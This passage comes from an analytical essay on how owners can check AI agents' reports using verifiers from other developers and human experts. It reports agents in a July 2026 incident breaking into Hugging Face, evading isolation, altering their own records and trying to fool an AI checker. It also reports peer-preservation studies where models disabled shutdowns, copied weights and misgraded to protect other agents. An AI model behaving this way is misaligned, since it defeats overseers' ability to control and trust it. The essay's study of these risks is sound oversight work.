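| One by Claude, one by GPT-5.4, one by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 87 of 150 (58.0%) |
| Two by GPT-5.4 | 29 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| One by Claude, one by GPT-5.4 | 29 | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

Replacing one of the two Claude reviews with a GPT-5.4 review raised the share of errors found by 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22). But the mixed pair found only 4 points more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, which could be chance. GPT-5.4 may have helped mainly because it was the better reviewer, and the experiment can't separate this from the benefit of using a different model.

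A less capable outside model didn't help in the same way. With the same prompt, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash found 24% of the errors in an average session, compared with 27% for Claude.

The results also depended on the type of work. Song scored each setup on the errors it found and its false alarms. On tutorials, every setup with an outside model scored higher than every setup with Claude, but on code, Claude in a fresh session scored higher than any outside model.

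Gaps in knowledge also caused some of the outside models' false alarms, about 9% according to Song's keyword search. In most of these cases, the reviewer flagged a real tool or feature as nonexistent. Similarly, a verifier trained on old web pages might reject the pump company's accounts for using the new, correct tax rate.

Song's audit of the records weakened some of the evidence. Song removed the run whose descriptions appeared in the script that wrote them, along with 14 outside reviews that had crashed, timed out or produced unreadable output. The original scoring had counted those reviews as finding no errors. Song had previously reported that Claude reviewed its work significantly better in a fresh session than in the original conversation, but the difference was no longer significant without the suspicious run.

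The remaining 330 records of Claude's reviews contain no raw model output, so nobody can fully verify them. Two other problems could have favoured GPT-5.4. Song has no record of which folder GPT-5.4 could read during the reviews, so it might have had access to the answer key, although none of its findings mentioned it. The program that matched findings to planted errors also relied partly on Korean keywords, so it may have missed some of Claude's findings, because 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main run were in English.

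Song repeated the comparison on public data from an older benchmark. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with an outside one raised the share of errors caught by only 0.5 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from zero. That benchmark used much older models and a different task. The 14-point gain is still encouraging, but it needs to be replicated with complete records.

### Why correlated reviewers can still help

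Song's experiment found a gain even though the two models tended to miss the same errors. Claude missed 94 of the 150 planted errors. GPT-5.4 caught 29 of those, leaving 65 that both models missed. If their misses had been independent, GPT-5.4 would have caught about 40 of the 94. The correlation between their misses was about 0.31.

The second review added a lot because the first had missed so much. If two verifiers each missed only 10% of false reports, with the same correlation between their misses, adding the second would raise the share caught from 90% to about 96%. But 3.8% of false reports would still get past both, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

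### Ability and variety

Improvements in individual models can easily outweigh the benefit of combining different ones. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduced CRED, a University of Zurich benchmark that measures how well AI verifiers find errors in economics papers on government policy. Early reasoning models from 18 months earlier found only about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

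Even if the early models had made fully independent errors, it would have taken five of them to match the best model of February, and 13 to match Codex 5.6 Sol. A second verifier can also catch few more errors when the first misses only 1%, at least if those errors are typical of the ones the owners care about.

The 99% figure is for papers with one error each, and verifiers found a smaller share when a paper contained several. It measures recall, the share of errors found, and doesn't count false alarms. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on an earlier model, Codex 5.5 high, so that result doesn't show how many false alarms Codex 5.6 Sol raises in reaching 99%. They also found that verifiers' confidence scores were too unreliable to use in deciding when a paper could go without human review. Variety did help with cost, because combinations of mostly open-weight models were highly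 cost-effective.

Other tests found much lower detection rates. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one flaw in each of 200 articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Science* and asked four models to peer-review them. The best model found 60.5% of the flaws and the worst found 17.0%. CRED's verifiers work from a defined set of error types, whereas Hamroun's models wrote general reviews. This difference may explain some of the gap between 60.5% and 99%.

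Hamroun also had the models review the original articles, which had passed peer review. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of them, and another for all of them. Owners who choose a verifier only by how many flaws it finds might pick one that objects to every report.

A larger model isn't always a better verifier either. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models the same 300 claims and the same evidence. A model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 claims correctly, while a model three times as large from the same family judged only 156 correctly because it declined to decide far more often. Asking the small model about each claim five times, with the evidence passages reordered each time, and taking the majority verdict raised its score to 196.

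They also tested a procedure in which two models proposed quotations for and against a claim and a third, the auditor, judged what each quotation established. Using an auditor from another family did not make the procedure's verdicts more accurate or more independent of a single model's verdicts.

This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that verifiers favour answers like their own. The auditor may have had little of another model's reasoning to favour, because it read the evidence and the proposed quotations but didn't know which model had proposed them or what they were meant to prove. If so, hiding the reporter's reasoning could remove some of the same-family bias without using a verifier from another developer.

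### Eight models as conference reviewers

Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes a recent study of scientific peer review that tested a much larger mixed panel. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi, review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Even combined, the eight reviews omitted 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had named.

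Some of those weaknesses may have been unimportant or wrong. The measure treats human reviewers' lists as the standard and gives no credit for problems that only the models found. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. The missing 33–47% is therefore best read as a difference from human reviewers, and probably only part of it is real errors that the panel missed.

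The eight models' combined ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as the combined ratings of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. That could still help a conference that has trouble finding reviewers, but it is equivalent to far fewer than eight human reviewers. *Position*, a paper that compares AI and human reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference, also found that AI reviewers agreed with each other too much, both about individual papers and across papers.

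Letting the models read each other's reviews brought their ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings. An owner who saw only the final ratings might have mistaken the greater agreement for greater accuracy.

Wei and colleagues also asked nine models to decide from reviews whether to accept each paper. When the models read AI-written reviews, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on the same 11.2% of papers, compared with 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews, because the conferences had used them to make their decisions. Still, it shows that what a panel reads can affect how often all its members disagree with the conference, even when they come from different model families.

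### Building a panel

The owners need a set of realistic false reports to measure how many of the first verifier's misses a second one catches, and some true reports to count false alarms. They should also compare a mixed pair with two runs of the best single model, as Song did. Otherwise, they could mistake the benefit of a better model for the benefit of a different one.

Agreement between two verifiers is poor evidence of whether a verifier from another developer catches more errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google checked whether reviews had found known planted errors, and their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. When a very similar panel judged whether other complaints about the papers were valid, with no answer key, the correlation was only 0.32 to 0.58. Verifiers can agree because a task is easy and disagree because it is ambiguous,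 so neither result shows how many errors they share.

Adding verifiers usually adds false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) found that repeating one auditor on general-purpose code caught more errors at a roughly constant rate of false alarms. Combining model families caught a wider range of errors, but with a higher rate of false alarms. Whether combining families is worthwhile depends on how long the owners take to investigate an objection and how much a missed error would harm them.

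Overlap also limits what another similar verifier can add. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives an example in which three AI reviewers look for papers that human experts would accept. Each reviewer finds 30 acceptable papers that the other two miss, each pair finds 6 that the third misses, and all three find the same 12. A fourth reviewer with similar habits could add at most 30, because adding reviewers can't increase the number of papers each finds alone.

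The same counts give an estimate of how many acceptable papers the whole panel missed. Among those that the third reviewer missed, only the first reviewer found 30, only the second found another 30, and both found 6 more. If the first two reviewers' choices were independent, both would have missed 30 × 30 / 6, or 150. If positively correlated, they would have missed more. The fourth reviewer could therefore find at most a fifth of the missing papers. The owners could make the same calculation with false reports, as long as somebody confirmed that the reports the verifiers caught were false.

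Each verifier should give its verdict before it sees any others. Pavlíček and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models moved their scores towards a score they had already seen, even when told to ignore it. They also cite evidence that a majority vote on models' first answers provides most of the benefit previously credited to debate between models. An ordinary program could collect the verdicts and show the owners any disagreements.

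Giving the verifiers different evidence could matter more than choosing different developers, as in the tax table example. Most of these experiments gave every reviewer the same material, so they don't measure how much different evidence would help. The owners could give one verifier the purchase invoices and another the delivery notes, then compare their pump counts.

A verifier should also be able to report that it has too little evidence. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the relevant evidence with passages about other claims, the models still gave verdicts on 7–14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been right because the models had learned the facts in training, but a model can't have learned in training how many pumps arrived at the warehouse last month. If the company's agents wrote both the invoices and the delivery notes, the two verifiers could calculate the same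 false number from different files.

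## What if an AI verifier misreports on purpose?

A verifier that found a report to be false and passed it anyway would be misreporting on purpose, whereas one that applies an outdated tax rate has made a mistake. Misreporting counts as deliberate if the model's reasoning or actions show that it had detected the problem, whether or not the model has feelings or loyalties.

Deliberate misreporting depends on the consequences of an honest verdict, so it can be concentrated in the few reports that matter most. This makes it different from mistakes, which depend on how hard a report is to check and on what the verifier has learned.

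Suppose the owners of the pump company use two verifiers that each miss 10% of ordinary false reports, independently of each other. Another 10 in every 1,000 false reports would, if caught, make the owners shut down the company's agents. Both verifiers deliberately pass all 10. Each verifier's overall miss rate is then 10.9%, and the correlation between their misses is only about 0.08. Together they catch 98% of false reports but miss the 10 most important ones.

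A test of the verifiers on 200 random false reports would include only about two of the critical kind. The owners could add more, but a verifier that misreports on purpose might behave differently if it recognises a test. The remedies for mistakes don't help much either. Better evidence won't correct a verifier that already knows a report is false, and a more capable verifier might only defend its false verdict more convincingly.

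The verdicts alone don't show whether two verifiers made the same mistake or both chose to protect the reporter. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes distinguishing coordination from correlation as the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI systems. Human cartels may leave minutes or written agreements, but two verifiers with the same tendency to protect a reporter wouldn't need to exchange messages.

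Some researchers build tools to detect collusion from models' internal activations. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) found that these tools mostly detect whether an agent was told to collude, rather than whether it decided to. In earlier tests, every colluding agent had received such an instruction and no honest agent had, so a tool could score well by detecting only the instruction. Such a tool might miss a verifier that misreports without being told to.

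### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face's systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not find out for about a week. The company then let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

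*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

The agents believed that an AI model would read the transcripts of their work to check whether they had cheated on the benchmark. OpenAI wasn't using such a checker, but the agents worked hard to find ways to fool one. The investigators' main evidence therefore came from systems that had been trying to deceive an AI verifier.

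The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and 1.2 million message-board entries. They had to delegate most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was checking the conduct of other copies of itself. The agents used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

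There were already reasons to distrust Sol. METR (2026) evaluated it in June and, after discarding the attempts in which it cheated, had no data for several of the longest tasks. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged cases of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its documentation.

Sol made several errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early scan for deception missed that agents had altered their own records. Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but nobody could have read that much material in six days.

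Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-sounding description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, but its assessment was even less accurate. It suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission.

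Song's context condition would require hiding the agents' reasoning from Sol, but the investigators couldn't do that because the reasoning was part of what they had to study.

Wijk and colleagues write that they "were not robust to the possibility" that Sol was deceiving them. They found no specific lie, but were not confident that they would have noticed one. They also worried that reading about agents helping each other might have made Sol more likely to do the same.

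The agents altered records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. The true share is probably higher, because Sol's scan missed some known cases and the investigators couldn't rule out subtler changes.

### What the investigators checked in other ways

One of the most useful checks compared messages from the message board with agent transcripts. The investigators took 100 random messages and tried to find the agent that had written each one. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, and they could trace only three of the 15 sampled messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later traced six of the 15, and a larger test suggested that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

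OpenAI then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, and the investigators repeated the test with a new sample. This time they traced 93 messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely agent, leaving one unexplained.

Sol-based agents also did this tracing, so it wasn't an anchor. But a person can confirm that a message appears at a given point in a transcript much more easily than a summary of an agent's motives. The result is still weak evidence of whether Sol described the transcripts accurately. A random sample could also easily fail to reveal that one crucial transcript was missing.

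The investigators read many messages and parts of transcripts themselves. Sol had selected most of the transcript passages, so reading them could reveal that it had misdescribed something but not that it had left something out. The investigators also read some passages chosen at random, which avoided this problem but covered very little of the material.

Other checks relied on OpenAI. The investigators interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth. They also asked for the exact times of 20 actions and found their reconstructed times accurate to within a few minutes.

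OpenAI also chose the dates and agreed on the questions the investigation would cover, and it could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment beyond the free credits. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

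### Would another developer's model have helped?

The investigators describe using only OpenAI's models for their analysis. They don't say in their published account of the access terms whether they could have used another developer's. OpenAI limited how much of the agents' raw reasoning the investigators could publish, so it might well have objected to sending full transcripts to a rival's servers. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that problem, though it might have made more mistakes.

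A model from another developer would not have been judging copies of itself, and might have been less likely to excuse the agents. The investigators could have given it a random sample of transcripts and read the passages where it disagreed with Sol. If it had labeled the malicious submission deceptive, for example, they would have had a reason to look more closely.

The second model would have been less useful against altered records, because it would have read the same false entries as Sol. It might also have adopted the agents' viewpoint after reading millions of words of their reasoning. Both problems could arise even if the second model were honest.

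### Models that protect other models

Yujin Potter and colleagues tested whether models would protect other AI agents without being asked to. Their paper, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), covers eight models from six developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Each model had to evaluate another agent's work or manage the server that held that agent's weights. If the model did its job faithfully, the other agent would be shut down.

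One scenario resembles the pump company's situation. The model summarises a year of another agent's financial results and grades them from A to C. The results show steady losses, so the guidelines require a C, which triggers the agent's shutdown. The model also finds a record of its past work with the agent, including a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

All eight models sometimes protected the other agent. They gave misleading information, disabled shutdown mechanisms, copied weights to other servers, or followed the rules only when they thought somebody was watching. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an agent it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro copied another agent's weights in up to 97% of trials. The models still protected the other agent when the earlier collaboration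 had gone badly, but less strongly.

These are among the most extreme results, and they don't measure how often a verifier would pass a false report. The evidence for false grades is also somewhat less direct, because Potter's team used GPT-4.1-mini to extract the grades from transcripts. The team could count disabled shutdowns and copied weights from the models' actions.

The models' written reasoning suggests that much of this was deliberate. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, weighed accurate scoring against protecting its partner. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, found that Kimi K2.5 recognised the conflict with its instructions and justified its choice in 99% of the transcripts where it misbehaved. GPT-4.1-mini classified the reasoning, so that figure also depends on its accuracy.

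The researchers set these artificial scenarios at a fictional company and designed them so that honest work would lead to a shutdown. Google DeepMind had found that models in earlier cases almost stopped protecting themselves when prompts no longer stressed the importance of reaching a goal. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the peer-preservation study, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such emphasis. The team also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied weights when it ran in tools that companies use to build real agents.

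The replication covered five models and mostly found the same pattern, with models giving more protection to agents that had cooperated well. But Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. Potter's team reran that model with the same setup and also got different results, possibly because Google had changed it. The owners therefore can't assume that a verifier that was honest last quarter will still be honest this quarter.

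### Does the protection extend to rivals' models?

The study shows that models from several developers protect other agents, but this does not by itself show that they protect models from other developers. Kahn does not say which developers' models the protected agents were supposed to be. *When AI Models Form Alliances*, by the software company Cierra, quotes one reply in which Gemini 3 refuses to delete "Gemini Agent 2", which sounds like another Gemini model.

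The replication replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Four models protected the employee about as much as the AI, though small differences could have gone undetected. This evidence is indirect, but a model that protects a human colleague probably wouldn't refuse to protect an agent just because a rival developer made it.

This result also fits one of the explanations Potter's team gave Fortune (2026), "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", better than it fits solidarity among AI systems. Developers may have separately trained this aversion into their models, much as similar training can give rival models the same mistakes. If so, switching to another developer's model would not necessarily avoid it.

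But models differ in how they act on it. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would lead to another agent's shutdown, while most of the other models tended to act covertly. An open refusal is much safer for the owners, because they know they have no verdict. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Rundong Yang tested four models from four developers and found three patterns: overriding the shutdown, refusing on ethical grounds and complying fully.

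These differences are a good reason to use a mixed panel. If the owners investigate whenever any verifier objects, one honest verifier that detects the problem is enough. A rival's model also shares no weights with the reporter, so it is less likely to be judging a copy of itself. But the owners don't know in advance which verifier will be honest, and a shared aversion to shutdowns could affect all of them on the same report.

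A model can also recognise misconduct without reporting it. Sol's scan of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person to the misconduct, and none in which an agent tried to. Some agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task. A verifier might do better, because reporting is its task.

The owners can reduce a verifier's motive to misreport by withholding two things it doesn't need to know, which are that the agents will be shut down if their report is false and how well it worked with them last quarter. The owners could also test the verifier by submitting each of several false reports in two fresh sessions and mentioning the shutdown in only one of the two. If the verifier passes more false reports when it knows about the shutdown, that would be evidence of deliberate misreporting. If it doesn't, the verifier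 may be honest, or it may have recognised the test.

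## When can human experts serve as the outside check?

The owners of the pump company could hire an accountant to check the report. An accountant who learned the trade from courses and clients' books has different training from any language model. The accountant may also know things nobody wrote down, such as that the supplier on the largest invoice closed last year. An accountant who signs a false statement can also lose a licence or face a lawsuit.

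People can also answer some questions that measurement can't. A surveyor can count 4,000 pumps in a warehouse, but only the owners can say whether they wanted that many. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) argue that people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human preferences. That is true of owners reporting their own preferences, but less so of an expert guessing at them.

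None of this guarantees that experts are accurate, or that they miss different things from AI verifiers.

### How reliable are experts?

Much of the evidence comes from scientific peer review. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two committees that didn't communicate, and they reached different decisions on 23% of them. Rerunning the review would have replaced roughly half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that each committee accepted about 23% of the papers. Random selection at that rate would have produced disagreement on about 35%, so the committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

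In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) split the reviews from that experiment into individual claims. They estimate that one reviewer raises only about 6% of the issues that a large pool of similar reviewers would together raise. The paper under review clearly refuted 18.2% of the concrete criticisms. A language model made that judgment using the final versions of the papers. Authors may have corrected those versions after the review, so the reviewers may have been wrong less often.

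Reviewers also miss most planted errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors inserted into a manuscript, and that training helped little. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

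An expert who misses 70% of errors would add little even if fully independent. In the earlier example, verifier A missed 10% of false reports, and adding the similar verifier B cut that to 4.6%. Adding the expert instead would cut it only to 7%, and doing better than B would take three such experts. An auditor whose job is to look for invented stock should miss fewer errors than a scientist reviewing a paper for general quality, but the owners would have to test this.

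People's errors are also correlated with AI's errors. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave the same questions to more than 420 people and to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. By majority vote, the people were right on 49.9% of the main test questions, and the model was right on 68.9%. If their errors had been independent, the people would have been right on about half of the questions the model got wrong, but they were right on only about 29%. That works out to a correlation of about 0.29, close to the 0.31 between Claude and GPT-5.4 in Song's experiment.

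Much of this correlation probably arises because some questions were harder than others for both people and models, as they ranged from spotting lies to graduate-level science. The participants were members of the public, and experts might share fewer errors with a model. In one test of detecting deception, people slightly outperformed the model (83.3% against 81.7%). They were better at noticing social manipulation, while the model was better at noticing technical threats.

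### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when one's own evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category supposedly suggested by a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

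| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop probably overstates the harm compared with having no AI, because correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column. The researchers also made up the suggestions themselves, so the study doesn't show how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

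Training people to evaluate AI output doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered this skill. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the advice, so the effect on those who read a wrong answer was probably larger.

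People may follow a wrong verdict even after reaching the right one themselves. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists on breast images with misleading AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

Some experts are less swayed by AI errors than others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal from 63% to 23%, but the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. That study had only nine readers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weak or no automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own work.

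Experts may defer to each other more than to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that reading came from AI rather than a person.

How owners ask for corrections can also affect what reviewers approve. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested 2,784 people on a data-labelling task and found that those who had to correct the AI errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. An accountant has a similar reason to approve a report if rejecting it means writing two pages and approving it takes only a signature.

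### Judging before or after seeing the AI's verdict

Experts can take the precaution of judging before they see the AI's answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify aircraft, then showed them advice and let them change their answers. In the trials that measured automation bias, cadets switched to a wrong answer from an AI 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. Rejecting correct advice was more common than following wrong advice.

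Pathologists and other medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also judged tissue images before seeing AI advice. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a decision threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgment in 38, about 7% of all assessments.

These rates are much lower than in the mammogram study, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the gap to the order alone. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders directly in a randomized trial of 70 clinicians. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on diagnostic cases, and those who judged first and then revised their answers scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better.

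Judging first therefore may not produce the most accurate final answer. But the owners need the expert's original judgment to catch what the AI verifiers missed. In Everett's trial, the clinicians' original answers scored 75%. Their revised answers were more accurate partly because they included the AI's opinion, so treating them as separate from the AI's would count some of the same evidence twice.

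Experts' answers can also influence the AI. When clinicians submitted their own answers along with the case, the AI's list included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen them. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently first. The owners should therefore also withhold the accountant's verdict from the AI verifiers.

### Experts who let AI do the judging

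If an accountant pastes the report into a chatbot and signs the answer, the verdict comes from a trained model, so it doesn't serve as an outside check. The chatbot may even run on the same model as one of the owners' verifiers.

Experts who share an AI critique can look more certain than they are. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people working from one AI critique gave a paper scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is only one paper, but the narrower spread is what you would expect if the four people relied on the same source.

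The best evidence on how common this is comes from ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference. It banned some reviewers from using language models and let others use them only to understand papers and polish their own text. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of the others admitted at least one forbidden use. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, classified only 52.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written.

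The survey probably understates the problem, because it excluded reviewers the conference had caught and some of the others may not have answered honestly. Pangram's figure includes reviews with only some AI text and may include false alarms. Pangram also estimated that about 21% of the reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference were entirely AI-written, according to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026).

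Polishing a review with AI doesn't necessarily change its judgment. ICML randomly assigned papers to two review policies, one of which banned AI, and the average scores were almost identical (3.31 and 3.32 out of 6). But many reviewers ignored the ban, and similar averages don't show whether the reviewers of each paper had started to miss the same flaws.

The problem extends beyond peer review. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a study of 48,340 people in which about half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules, and over half reported hiding their AI use and presenting the output as their own. An auditor's or data labeller's promise not to use AI is therefore weak evidence that they won't use it.

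It is difficult to detect reviewers who use language models. ICML hid instructions in the papers that told any language model to include two phrases, chosen from about 170,000, in its output. The chance of a single false alarm in 53,000 reviews was about 1 in 10,000. But the test flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews for which language models were banned. It could catch only reviewers who uploaded the paper and left both phrases in the review.

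Detectors that examine the text can catch more but make more mistakes. They often label a human review as AI-written when the reviewer only used AI to polish it. *PEERREVEAL* (Li, Duarte and Li, 2026) presents a detector that compares a review's claims with those in AI reviews of the same paper. On 5,430 deliberately difficult reviews, it scored 82.4% at telling human-written, AI-rewritten and AI-generated reviews apart, on a measure that gives the three categories equal weight. A version trained only on ordinary machine-learning reviews scored 48.1% on the difficult reviews from that field. Even a perfect text detector could miss experts who read an AI's verdict, adopt it and write the review themselves.

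### When the work is too much or too hard

Human checking is slow. Participants in Jain's study checked whether single sentences were true, at a rate of about 13 to 25 an hour. At that rate, one person would need between 120 and 230 hours to check a report of 3,000 sentences. The work can also grow much faster than the supply of experts. Submissions to ICML, for example, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026.

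Some work is also too hard for the people available. On the graduate-level science questions in Xu's test, the participants' majority answer was right 44.3% of the time, while GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, was right 68.2% of the time. Specialists would do better in their own fields, but few owners could hire a specialist for every claim.

An expert who can't follow an analysis can still check parts of it. An engineer who doesn't understand a new motor's design can ask whether the safety test used the load the motor will carry. An accountant reviewing an inventory of pumps can ask who counted them and demand the original count sheet, and the owners can open a few crates to check the contents. These checks can expose a wrong question or invented data, but they can't show that the conclusions follow from the evidence.

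Asking for a paper's data and code can reveal whether its results are reproducible. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a 2018 study that requested the data and code for 204 papers in *Science*. The researchers could reproduce the results of only 26% of them.

Human checks are more useful when made early. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes AI-assisted social science in which people approve decisions before anyone sees the estimates that depend on them. This prevents an attractive result from influencing whether they accept the method. The paper didn't measure how carefully people reviewed the decisions, so the timing alone doesn't show that their approval means much.

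### Can AI help experts without replacing their judgment?

Jain's study at Google DeepMind offers the most encouraging evidence. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average person. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the people could also see search results and quotations that the AI had found.

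On the 280 difficult sentences, seeing only the search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and didn't significantly change it when the verdict was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% if the AI was right, but if it was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than without help.

Jain and colleagues also tried a short debate, in which people saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. This avoided the over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy. A longer debate might have worked better. Earlier research suggests that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

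The benefits also faded with practice. In a later round, people's unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%, and seeing the AI's evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences. Seeing its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

Xu's team found a similar imbalance when it showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which the model was unsure. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model's answer was right, but only by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. Another method, in which the model split each question into smaller ones, didn't help people detect deception. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced questions about gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

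I think these experiments support using AI to find evidence for experts more than using it to advise them. Even then, the model chooses what the expert sees. Jain's system guaranteed that its quotations came from the web pages it cited, but it could still leave out a crucial page, just as Sol could leave out a crucial transcript in the Hugging Face investigation. The owners should write the question themselves and also let the expert search independently.

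A checklist carries a similar risk, because it can draw every reviewer's attention away from whatever it omits. Still, when Liu and colleagues gave 20 people checklists that a language model had filled in, the participants' rankings of papers moved much closer to the conference's own.

### Conditions for a human anchor

A surveyor's count of the pumps can serve as an outside check if the surveyor records it before seeing the agents' figure or any AI verdict. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends the same order for pathologists and a record of every case in which they override the AI. If the surveyor changes the count after seeing an AI verdict, the owners should keep both numbers and treat only the first as independent.

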